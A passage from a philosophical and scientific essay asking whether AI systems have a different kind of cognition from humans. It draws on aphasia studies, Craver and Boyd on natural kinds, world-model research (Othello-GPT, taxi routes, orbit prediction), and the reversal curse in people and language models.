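An AI system can be used as evidence for (a) without assuming that it shares our architecture. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund et al., 2026) relies on knowing what its model lacks. On a leading theory, people name a picture in two stages, by choosing a word and then assembling its sounds. LLaVA, a model that takes pictures and text as input, chooses among pieces of written text and has no stage for assembling sounds. Yang and colleagues predicted that adding random noise to its weights would make it produce errors of word choice, such as "dog" for "cat", on the same pictures as people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They predicted that errors of sound, such as "mat" for "cat", would not match in this way.

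Yang and colleagues compared the model with 88 patients on 175 pictures. The correlation was 0.32 for errors of meaning, but only about 0.11 for real words that sound like the right one and 0.08 for unrecognizable invented words. Neither of the last two was statistically significant. This mostly fits the two-stage theory. Invented words that resemble the right word fit it less well, because their correlation was 0.35 even though psychologists define them by their sound. Yang and colleagues had said in advance that the correlation for this category could be either high or low.

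We can learn about people from the comparison only if the model chooses words roughly as they do. An AI system is therefore most useful as evidence for (a) where it resembles us, whereas (b) depends on how it differs.

The lack of a shared architecture isn't an objection to (b), because (b) itself says that people and AI systems don't share one. Anyone who assumed that both are versions of a single design would rule out (b) before looking at any evidence. But supporters of (b) can't use the lack of a shared architecture as a premise either, because being unable to assume that two systems have the same design is different from knowing that their designs differ. They have to show the difference, and test scores are a poorer guide to what is inside each system without the universality assumption, partly because the two systems may need different amounts of a shared resource for the same task.

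### Craver on splitting kinds

The philosopher Carl Craver examined a similar step from separate mechanisms to separate kinds. His example in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (Craver 2004) is again H.M., who lost the ability to form declarative memories, which are memories of facts and events. He kept his procedural memory, so he could still learn new skills. Craver reconstructs the usual argument as follows:

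1. One can disrupt declarative and procedural memory independently.
2. If one can disrupt two things independently, they have distinct realizers, meaning the parts or mechanisms that make each one up.
3. So declarative and procedural memory have distinct realizers.
4. An instance of a natural kind has only one realizer. If something has two, it is really two kinds.
5. So declarative and procedural memory are distinct kinds of memory.

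Craver accepts the conclusion but doubts the principle in the fourth step, which he calls "No Dissociable Realization". The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran used similar reasoning to argue that the self is an illusion. A disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than the same disc surrounded by big ones, yet people who reach for it open their fingers by the right amount. After carbon monoxide poisoning, a patient known as D.F. could not recognize the shapes of objects but could still post a letter through a slot. One visual system seems to recognize objects while another guides the hand, and Ramachandran concluded that no single self is in charge of both.

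If the principle were true, it would rule out many kinds besides the self. A mouse has countless separate mechanisms, yet biologists still count mice as one kind. Similarly, either kidney can fail while the other works, so blood filtering has two separate realizers, but nobody concludes that there are two kinds of filtering.

Craver uses the kidneys to show that separate mechanisms are not enough to split a kind. We split a kind only when the candidates also differ in origin and in context, meaning what triggers them and what role they play. Declarative and procedural memory meet this condition. Facts and events trigger declarative memories, which we use in conversation, while we acquire procedural memories by doing things. Procedural memory also evolved earlier, since even sea slugs have it, and it appears earlier in childhood.

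Craver does not claim this condition is sufficient. D.F.'s two visual systems also differ in context and origin, but Craver still doesn't want to split the self. He therefore distinguishes activities from entities. Remembering is an activity, and we explain it by finding the parts that produce it, so it makes sense to split it when those parts differ. Selves and mice are entities, which do many things by many mechanisms. We recognize an entity by a cluster of properties that regularly occur together, and finding several mechanisms inside it is no reason to split it.

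Human and machine abilities easily meet the condition about context and origin. A person's arithmetic comes from evolution, childhood and school, and serves purposes such as shopping. A language model's arithmetic comes from training on text, and a prompt triggers it. The origins are not completely independent, because people wrote most of the text. A pocket calculator also meets the condition, so meeting it gives little support to (b).

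Craver's principle also concerns two mechanisms in one individual. A person and a machine are two individuals, and multiple realizability allows different mechanisms to produce the same kind of ability in each. Craver also distinguishes activities from entities. If a whole mind is an entity, like a mouse, then a different mechanism for one ability might make that ability a different kind of ability without making the mind a different kind of mind. An inference from a strange way of doing one thing to a strange kind of mind therefore has to depend on the cluster as a whole.

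### Clusters and what holds them together

The philosopher Richard Boyd developed the idea that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. The boundaries of these kinds can be fuzzy. *From Checklists to Clusters* describes the view and applies it to intelligence. Biological species are the standard example. Their members resemble each other because of shared ancestry, reproduction and adaptation to similar conditions, and an unusual member still belongs to the species. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, say that Boyd's view is becoming the received one, but object that it neglects many kinds.

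On this view, an unusual profile matters less than what produces it. Peacocks and peahens look very different, and so do caterpillars and butterflies. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* tries to reconcile such variety within a species with the claim that species are natural kinds. If one kind can have members with very different profiles, a jagged profile can't be sufficient for (b). It isn't necessary either, since two systems could have the same abilities for unrelated reasons.

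People with brain damage are a counterexample to any argument that a mind is of a different kind because it has only some of the abilities that normally occur together. H.M. lacked an ability that normally accompanies the ones he kept, and he was as human as anyone. Perhaps an AI system can also lack such an ability without having a different kind of cognition.

The natural reply is that damage explains H.M.'s case. The processes that produce ordinary human minds also produced his, and then a surgeon removed part of his brain. A dog that has lost a leg is still a dog for much the same reason. A language model has no such history connecting it to the human cluster. With a small change, the reply also works for developmental disorders, because an affected child's mind comes from human development under altered conditions.

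I think the reply succeeds, but at a price.

If a mind's kind depends on how it came about and how it works, H.M. had a human mind whatever his test scores. By the same standard, an AI system's scores can't show that it has a different kind of mind unless they reveal something about how it works. Those who think AI shares our kind of cognition also need evidence about how it works. If they describe a language model as a mind like ours with amnesia, they need to show that the rest of it works as the rest of H.M.'s mind did.

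### What would count as evidence

A profile shared by many AI systems would support (b). A single system with odd abilities might just be an exception, and if every system were odd in its own way, "AI" would name a mixed collection of non-human systems rather than a cognitive kind. Han and colleagues found some agreement among six models from four different families. For each model, they ranked pairs of tasks by how many important neurons the tasks shared. The average similarity between the models' rankings was 0.70, on a measure where 1 means identical and about 0 means unrelated. This suggests that the models share a common organization, though one that resembles ours.

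The profile should also be stable over time. Weakness at mathematics fails this test, since Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks in the subject. The ratio that Mineault and colleagues calculated from task lengths is a better candidate, because it hardly changed while the models improved enormously. The profile should withstand deliberate attempts to change it too. If a few examples in the prompt or a little fine-tuning removes a weakness, the weakness is probably better evidence of how someone prepared the model than of what kind of system it is.

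Finally, the way the systems work should explain the profile. McCoy and colleagues met part of this requirement by predicting GPT-4's errors from the way developers train language models. Experiments on a model's internal activity can go further. Millière and Buckner point out that finding information in that activity doesn't show that the model uses it, so researchers have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes. In one such experiment, erasing information about whether a noun was singular or plural made a model worse at choosing the matching verb.

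A convincing case for (b) would combine these methods. Researchers would identify how several AI systems perform some ability, show that people perform it differently, and use the difference to predict new failures that people don't share. If the predictions also held for later systems, researchers could learn about some of the systems by studying others, as a cognitive kind is supposed to allow. Millière and Rathkopf expect that such research may eventually produce new categories to explain the strengths and weaknesses of machines. They recommend starting with human abilities as a search template and revising the categories as researchers learn more about the mechanisms.

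## Is fluent language with a weak grasp of the world foreign to human minds?

Researchers who use human abilities as a template for studying AI often start with the division between language and thought. In people, one can be impaired without the other, so fluent language with a weak grasp of the world may be less foreign to human minds than it looks. The chatbots of the early 2020s seemed to have this combination, and many people found it inhuman.

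### Formal and functional competence

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) divide language skill into two parts. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. For example, English speakers know that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, and that "a days" is wrong although "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to reason and act in the world. It depends on abilities that aren't specific to language, such as logic, factual knowledge, keeping track of events in a story and working out what other people think.

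Fluent speech normally comes from a person who can think, so listeners easily assume that a fluent machine can think too. Mahowald and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake, concluding that a model is a bad model of language because it reasons badly.

They judged that the language models of the time were close to human level in formal English but patchy in functional competence. GPT-3, for example, was good at adding two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones. That verdict is now out of date, at least for mathematics, where Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks. The distinction between formal and functional competence is still useful because it rests on evidence about people.

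In global aphasia, brain damage destroys nearly all of a person's ability to produce or understand language. Mahowald and colleagues report that people with severe aphasia can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. People with semantic dementia, a degenerative brain disease, have roughly the opposite problem. They can still speak, but they lose knowledge such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, and the loss shows even when they are tested with pictures. They are the closest human counterpart to a fluent model with a weak grasp of the world.

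Brain scans also support this. A network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, read computer code or listen to music.

### Logic without language

Logic is a harder case because a logical argument looks like a series of sentences. Many philosophers have held that we reason in the language we speak. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* by scanning the brains of healthy adults and studying two people with severe aphasia.

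The scanning study had 29 participants. The researchers located each person's language areas by comparing brain activity during sentences with brain activity during lists of invented words. Between 17 and 23 participants then did each of three reasoning tasks, and each task had an easier version for comparison.

- In the induction task, they saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and had to work out the rule. The easier version told them the rule and asked them to apply it.
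- In the deduction task, they judged arguments about, for example, a block that is not yellow if it is large. Easy arguments went from "large" to "not yellow", and hard ones went backward from "yellow" to "not large".
- In the pattern task, they looked for the odd one out among four geometric designs, which was obvious at a glance in the easier version.

If people reason in language, their language areas should respond more strongly to harder logic. The researchers found no significant difference between easy and hard problems in the deduction and pattern tasks. Harder induction problems produced a small increase, but the difference in response between sentences and invented words was more than four times as large. The language areas responded strongly to easy and hard deductions, presumably because participants had to read the sentences in both.

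The two patients, S.A. and G.S., had extensive damage to the language areas. They scored at or near chance on several grammar tests and had great trouble working out who did what in sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet S.A. found 19 of the 25 number rules he tried and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from 40 healthy people of similar ages. On a standard test of visual patterns they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, both about two standard deviations above the average for their age.

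Kean and colleagues acknowledge that two patients is a very small sample. They argue that only people with profound aphasia, who are rare, can settle the question, because anyone with a milder form might be reasoning with what remains of the language network. The deduction test is in words, so the patients could not take it, and the evidence on pure deduction comes only from the scans.

A brain may also reorganize after an injury, contrary to the subtractivity assumption. S.A. had lived with his injury for about three decades, long enough to develop a new way of reasoning. But G.S. had lived with his for at most five years and scored even better on the number rules, which makes reorganization a less likely explanation.

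The scans also showed that some kinds of reasoning use different brain areas. Induction and the pattern task activated the multiple demand network, a set of areas that respond to many kinds of mentally demanding work. Deduction activated other frontal and parietal areas. Thought therefore involves several distinct abilities, and a model could be good at one kind of reasoning and bad at another without departing from the human pattern.

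### Losing a part and never having it

Suppose a model writes well and reasons badly. If language and reasoning were a single ability in people, it would be hard to see the model as an incomplete version of us. But if they are separate, the model might have something like our language system and little else. The pattern is then about as likely whether AI is a different kind of cognition or an incomplete version of ours, so it is weak evidence for a difference in kind. Mahowald and colleagues tell critics of the models' arithmetic to "give language models a break", since the brain's language areas can't do arithmetic either.

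S.A. and G.S. alone do not support this argument, because they lost their language and kept their reasoning, while the model has the reverse pattern. People with semantic dementia are a closer match to the model, but they lose knowledge of the world. The nearest evidence on reasoning is that people with more damage to the multiple demand network score lower on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

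A stronger objection is that all of these people lost part of a complete mind. Someone with semantic dementia learned the word "pumpkin" while seeing, touching and eating pumpkins, and that experience may have shaped the language that survives the disease. A model trained only on text has had no such experience. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar objection to Mahowald and colleagues, arguing that even if language and thought use different mechanisms in adults, it doesn't follow that they develop separately in children.

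There is evidence that language and thought help each other develop. Mahowald and colleagues note that babies learn new categories more easily when they hear a name for them, and that children who gain access to language late are also late in learning to reason about other people's thoughts. Kean and colleagues say their results don't show whether children need language to learn to reason.

The human cases show that a mature language system can keep working after much else is lost, but not that one can develop on its own. Language models are better evidence that it can. One model, trained on about as many words as a child might hear, scored 86% on a test of English grammar on which people score 89%, whereas no child has learned grammar from text alone.

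This objection shows that the model and the patient reached similar profiles by different routes. But we already knew that from how developers train language models, so the profile adds nothing to the case for a different kind of cognition. The important question is whether the model's unusual route leaves something out.

Mahowald and colleagues suspect that a model can use language as people do only if it has separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that current models may need new designs or training methods if they lack this separation. Han and colleagues found that different neurons matter for language and for reasoning, which suggests that ordinary training already produces some separation.

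None of this shows that a model trained to predict sequences lacks a grasp of the world. Researchers test for a world model, which is an internal representation of how a domain is structured and changes that a system can use to answer new questions. Most of the clearest tests use small networks and simple worlds, where researchers know exactly what there is to learn.

### A sliding puzzle

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trains a small language model to solve the 15 puzzle. The player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until the tiles are in order.

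Bhatia invented a 17-symbol language for the puzzle: one symbol for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. A "sentence" starts with 16 symbols describing the starting board, then lists the tile that moves at each step, and ends with a full stop when the puzzle is solved. A conventional program solved a million random boards, and the model trained on those solutions by predicting the next symbol.

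The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards, and on 2,996 of them it made exactly the moves the teaching program would have made. It can't have memorized the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

Bhatia next gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

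The training data explains this. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. People instead start with easy puzzles and work up to hard ones.

The failure on the solved board is especially informative. Every training solution ends at that board, so the model had seen it a million times in training and had learned to write a full stop there. But it had only reached the board after a long series of moves, and it responded differently when the same board was the starting position. A system with a full world model of the puzzle would treat the two situations as the same.

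The model could still have had a representation of the board that tracked the tiles accurately on familiar boards but not on unfamiliar ones. Finding out whether it did requires looking inside the network.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to look inside is *Emergent World Representations* by Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022). They trained a network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. The network received only the list of squares played, without the rules or any information that there was a board.

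The model's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorization, the researchers trained another copy on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, then tested it on games that began with that move. Its error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes, small programs that predict the state of each square from the activity inside the network. The best probes got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter for probes of an untrained network. This shows that the trained network contains the information, though it might not use it.

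To test that, Li and colleagues changed the network's internal activity. If *x* is the activity, *B′* is the board they wanted the probe to report, and *L* measures how far the probe's report is from *B′*, they repeatedly applied the step

*x* ← *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*

This shifts the activity in the direction that brings the report closer to *B′*, by an amount that depends on *α*. In effect, they flipped one disc on the internal board and left the list of moves unchanged. If the network used this board, its predictions should now be legal on the altered one, and they nearly always were. On average, the network wrongly included or omitted 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. The method worked just as well for boards that can't arise in a legal game and so could never have appeared in its training data.

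Later work strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a much simpler probe works if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven types of model and reported more direct evidence that they learn the board.

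### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) judged networks trained on taxi routes much less favourably in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Each route named a starting point and a destination, then listed the turns between them, such as "north" or "south-west". The networks predicted the next turn, and nearly 100% of their predictions were legal. One network, trained on the shortest routes, found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

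Making legal moves is weaker evidence of understanding a game board than it seems. The researchers describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs tall, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They therefore checked whether the networks treated two routes to the same place as equivalent. If *q*(*s*) is the situation that a sequence of turns *s* leads to, and *L*(*s*) is the set of continuations the network accepts after it, then a perfect world model requires that

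if *q*(*s*₁) = *q*(*s*₂), then *L*(*s*₁) = *L*(*s*₂)

Bhatia's model breaks this rule when it treats a solved board differently depending on how the board came about. The taxi networks often broke it too. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and another trained on random wandering through the streets scored 0.50.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that the wandering network's routes implied. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone did not seem to explain the false streets and flyovers.

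Detours exposed the weakness in practice. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability, the shortest-route network produced valid routes only 66% of the time, down from 99% without detours. The wandering network did much better, but it still failed about half the time when that chance was 75%.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026) examined the wandering network's internal activity and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could use this activity to tell, at least 90% of the time, when the taxi was there. They could also identify the next intersection along a street in 89% of cases.

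They confirmed that the network uses the map by "teleporting" the taxi. If *h* is the network's internal activity and *u* is the pattern that stands for an intersection, they made the change

*h* ← *h* + *αu*(new place) − *βu*(old place)

For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then usually chose the turn that led to the destination from the new place, even though the list of turns had not changed.

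The network's routes implied such a strange map because its patterns for more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of its activity and can interfere with each other. This is a case of the superposition that Gorton and Lewis use to explain adversarial examples. On long journeys far from the destination, which were very rare in training, the pattern for the taxi's true position weakened. The pattern for another intersection could then override it, and the network might output a turn that was legal there but impossible where the taxi was.

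This may also explain why random errors produced a better map. A network that loses track of its position makes turns that would be right somewhere else, so its errors aren't random.

When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the network's pattern for the correct position, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for treating equivalent routes alike rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This is good evidence that losing track of its position causes many of the network's failures, though much remains unexplained because the second score reached only 0.69.

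This defence does not apply to the networks trained on efficient routes, because by the same measure only 13% to 17% of intersections were reliably identifiable inside them. The wandering network had seen far more routes, and more varied ones. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games did well on their tests and one trained on championship games did badly. In both cases, the networks trained on skilled behaviour learned less about the world than those trained on random behaviour.

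A network that has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position would also be much more like a human taxi driver than a network with no map.

### Orbits without gravity

In physics, too, it is possible to predict something without understanding it, as human astronomers once did. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately, but only later did Isaac Newton explain them by a law of gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained on orbits would learn Newton's law.

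They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems until its predictions were almost perfect. Then they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a system that already represents what determines the force. By Newton's law,

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. The network's forces were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described its answers, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

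Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb for particular tasks. Similarly, when they fine-tuned a network trained on Othello games to report the whole board, it often made errors that didn't change which moves were legal, as if it had learned only as much about the board as it needed. Training on games still helped with learning to say which colour had more discs. A network with that training reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without it.

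Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit network's failure to learn gravity to how it was built and trained. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. They gave their own networks coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

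What these networks learned depended on how much of the past they could use. With 100 past positions available, a network represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, as Kepler might have done. With only two, it represented the force almost perfectly. There is a simple reason why two positions should push a network toward Newton. If *r*(*t*) is now the planet's position at time *t*, *a* is its acceleration and Δ*t* is a short interval, then approximately

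*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) = 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*Δ*t*²

The network already has the two positions on the right, so it only needs to compute the acceleration, which is force divided by mass.

This reply shows that networks of this type can represent forces, which the earlier result had put in doubt. It doesn't show that they can use them, because Liu and colleagues read the forces from the network's activity and didn't test it on a new task. They also used simpler orbits than the original ones. And the network that had learned ellipses made better long-range predictions, so training for prediction alone does little to favor Newtonian forces over ellipses.

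A system that predicts orbits very accurately without a law of gravity is hardly alien, since Kepler also predicted orbits without one. It is stranger that the first network's implied law of gravity changed from one sample to the next.

### How far the gap remains in frontier models

These networks were trained only on taxi turns, game moves or orbits. A frontier model's training data also includes maps, rule books and physics textbooks, so it could fail for different reasons or not at all.

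The 2024 study included an early test of large language models, which were given clues about which of three people sat in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about what else could be true, scoring only 0.21 for consistency.

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues gave a small version of the orbit test to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them. They had to fill in the other force values without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. The models' training text covered Newton's law repeatedly, so they probably failed to recognize that it applied. That is different from having no world model,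 and it is a more human failure, since people also sometimes know a formula but don't realize that an exam question calls for it.

Both tests are now old. In a slightly newer example, Mineault and colleagues got impossible chess positions from models of late 2025, which suggests that the models did not reliably apply the rules of chess while writing code. The 2026 studies of puzzles, taxis and orbits explain how such gaps can arise, but they use small networks, so they can't show how large the gap is in the best current systems.

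"Fluent but unable to reason" no longer accurately describes those systems. Any remaining weakness is more likely to show in unfamiliar situations, where a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it. Researchers would need to give people the same tests before calling even that a human-AI dissociation, and none of these studies included that comparison.

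## Does the reversal curse separate machine learning from human learning?

Researchers have given people and language models the same test for the reversal curse, a well-known machine failure. Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't. A model trained on "A is B" may fail on questions that require "B is A".

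They fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*, with each fact worded in 30 different ways. The name always came before the description for some of the invented celebrities and after it for others. For a third group, the facts appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that facts like these are reversible. The table shows the share of questions that the largest GPT-3 model then answered correctly.

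| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The score of 50% is partly a result of the marking, since a description is harder to match word for word than a name. On the reversed questions, where the model read a description and had to give the name, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. The pattern was the same with smaller GPT-3 models, a larger set of facts and a model from another company.

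Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named correctly and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't know what text GPT-4 was trained on, and using only parents it had already named favors the forward direction. But the Llama-1 models, which weren't used to choose the names, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

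The phrase "B is A" is a simplification. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the halves of a statement doesn't always produce a valid one. For example, "whales are mammals" doesn't imply "mammals are whales". A fair test has to use the proper inverse, such as "is the child of" for "is the mother of".

### Why the reverse direction gets no training

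Take a training sentence in which a name *A* comes before a description *B*. Leaving out the linking words, next-word training tries to reduce

loss = −log *P*(*A*) − log *P*(*B* | *A*)

The second term gets smaller when the model gives *B* a higher probability after *A*, so training adjusts the weights to make the film more likely after "Daphne Barrington". The loss does not include *P*(*A* | *B*), the probability of the name after the description. Making the name more likely after the description would not reduce the loss, so training does not favor that change. Berglund and colleagues call the adjustment "myopic" because it depends on predicting *B* from *A* now, not on having to predict *A* from *B* later.

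This explains why 30 wordings of a fact don't help if they all put the name first, but not fully why including some celebrities in both orders didn't help with the others. A better learner might have learned from those examples that such facts usually hold in both directions, and applied this to the rest.

### A fact in the weights and a fact in the prompt

The reversal curse almost disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models a fact in one order and asked for it in the other. The smallest model, with 350 million weights, got more than 96% right, and the larger ones got everything right. The same network could therefore reverse a fact in its prompt but not one it had learned through fine-tuning, which is a dissociation within a single system.

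In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of learning more systematically. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the whole set in its prompt. With the documents in its prompt, the model reversed nearly every fact about the invented celebrities. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero on four-choice questions, where guessing would get 25%. It did worse than guessing because it chose names that had come at the end of a sentence in training, whatever the question was. GPT-4's cipher answers drifted toward probable wording in a similar way.

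Fine-tuning did better when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built one from 110 real categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with invented ones. A model fine-tuned on the equivalent of "birds include eagles" could sometimes infer that eagles are a type of bird. The researchers suggest that other facts in the training data, such as that eagles have wings, gave the model another way to infer the answer. The model still did much better with the documents in its prompt. But the total failure in the first experiment seems to depend partly on the facts being isolated, unlike most of what people know.

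So language models fail to reliably reverse only isolated facts that they learned in one order in training. People have a mild version of the same problem. They can read the alphabet backward from a page, but they are slow to recite it backward from memory.

### The Chain Rank Task

In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, the psychologists Simon Jerome Han and James McClelland (2025) gave people and models the same things to learn. Their test, the Chain Rank Task, puts Einstein, Elvis Presley and three American presidents in an invented order of skill at chess.

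During the learning stage, participants judged whether statements such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein" were true or false, then saw the correct answer. The statements compared only neighbours in the ranking, and the two names in a pair always appeared in the same order. Participants could learn that Lincoln was better than Einstein, not worse, but they never saw a statement comparing the two that began with Einstein. After 20 rounds, they took a test without feedback. It included reversed statements, such as "Einstein is worse than Lincoln", and statements that required linking several facts, such as "Lincoln is better than Kennedy", which follows if Lincoln is better than Einstein and Einstein is better than Kennedy.

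Han and McClelland analysed results from only the 54 of 72 participants who got at least 80% right in the last four rounds of learning. They also fine-tuned three open models, DeepSeek 67B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, on the same statements. Half of the rankings put Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, and the other half put Presley above Einstein. The table gives average accuracy on the test.

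| | Einstein above Presley | Presley above Einstein |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned models | 78.5% | 72.8% |

These averages make the models look better at generalizing than they were, because a fifth of the test repeated statements from the learning stage, which the models had learned perfectly. On reversed statements, the models did no better than guessing, while people remained accurate. The models also did worse than people on statements that required linking facts.

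Better memory does not explain why people succeeded, because they remembered the original statements slightly less well than the fine-tuned models did. People did learn the statements faster, reaching 90% accuracy in about 10 rounds, while the models took 35.

Han and McClelland also conclude that expectations about Einstein and Presley influenced the models more than they influenced people. The fine-tuning evidence for this is weak. When Presley ranked higher, accuracy fell by 5.8 points for the models and 4.6 for people. Only the models' drop was statistically significant, but the study tested just 54 people and could easily have missed a real effect in them.

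### The people who made a list

After the test, Han and McClelland asked the 54 participants how they had approached it. Of these, 37 said they had relied heavily on an explicit ranking during the test, and 29 said they had already done so while learning. These "rankers" had combined separate statements into a single ordered list without being told to. With such a list in mind, it makes no difference which name a question mentions first. The rankers were faster than the other participants and about 10 percentage points more accurate.

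The other participants seem to have memorized the statements one by one. They took longer over reversed statements than over the original ones, which suggests that they recalled the original and worked out the answer on the spot.

Models that had all the learning statements in their prompts did better than the fine-tuned models but worse than people, even when the models could reason in writing before answering. When Han and McClelland gave Llama 3.1 the finished ranking, it answered almost perfectly, so it could use a ranking but had not made good use of one on its own. When they gave it only the statements relevant to each question, it did about as well as people.

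This is the clearest evidence that people and language models learn differently from the same material, but the people had more chances to think about it. A person can pause between statements to consider what they have in common, and can stop to think during the test. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights and moves on to the next example, and Han and McClelland let models reason in writing only when the statements were in the prompt, not after fine-tuning. Excluding the quarter of participants who learned poorly may also have raised the human scores, if people who made a list found the statements easier to learn.

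The models date from 2024, before most developers trained models to reason at length. Han and McClelland also used only one fine-tuning method, LoRA, which trains a relatively small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how a current model would do, or of what a different training method could achieve.

### How well people and animals reverse what they learn

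People can recall some associations about equally well in either direction. In *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, Kahana (2002) showed 15 students pairs of unrelated nouns, such as "journey" and "worship". Later they saw one word of each pair and tried to recall the other. They recalled the second word from the first 56.9% of the time, and the first from the second 56.5% of the time.

The averages could be equal even if each pair had two separate links, with the forward link stronger for some pairs and the backward link stronger for others. Kahana therefore tested every pair twice. If the links were separate, success on the first test should predict success on the second better when both tests ran in the same direction. It predicted success about equally well when the direction changed. On a measure where 1 is a perfect association, the average was 0.88 for two tests in the same direction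 and 0.91 for tests in opposite directions. Kahana concludes that people store such a pair as a single unit, or at least as two links that are almost perfectly correlated.

But the conditions were unusually favorable, because the students saw both words together and knew that either could be the question. After recalling one word from a longer list, people are about twice as likely to go on to the next word as to go back to the previous one. Kahana describes an experiment in which people became faster over 15 rounds of forward recall, then slowed almost to their original speed when the direction changed. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Why we don’t serve “cheese and macaroni”*, people do form separate forward and backward links between words with related meanings. Berglund and colleagues mention human effects of this sort, but know of none as extreme as the total failure of their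 models.

Many animals fail at a similar task. An animal might learn to choose a vertical line after seeing red, and then have to choose red after seeing a vertical line. In 1982 the psychologist Murray Sidman and his colleagues reported that most of the children they tested could reverse such pairings with very little training, while monkeys and baboons could not. Of 24 animal studies published up to 2007, 11 found no sign of the ability, though pigeons and sea lions have sometimes shown it after carefully designed training. *Questioning robustness of a human proto-symbolic capacity* notes that researchers generally treat the ability as a building block of human symbolic thought and as something that separates humans from other animals.

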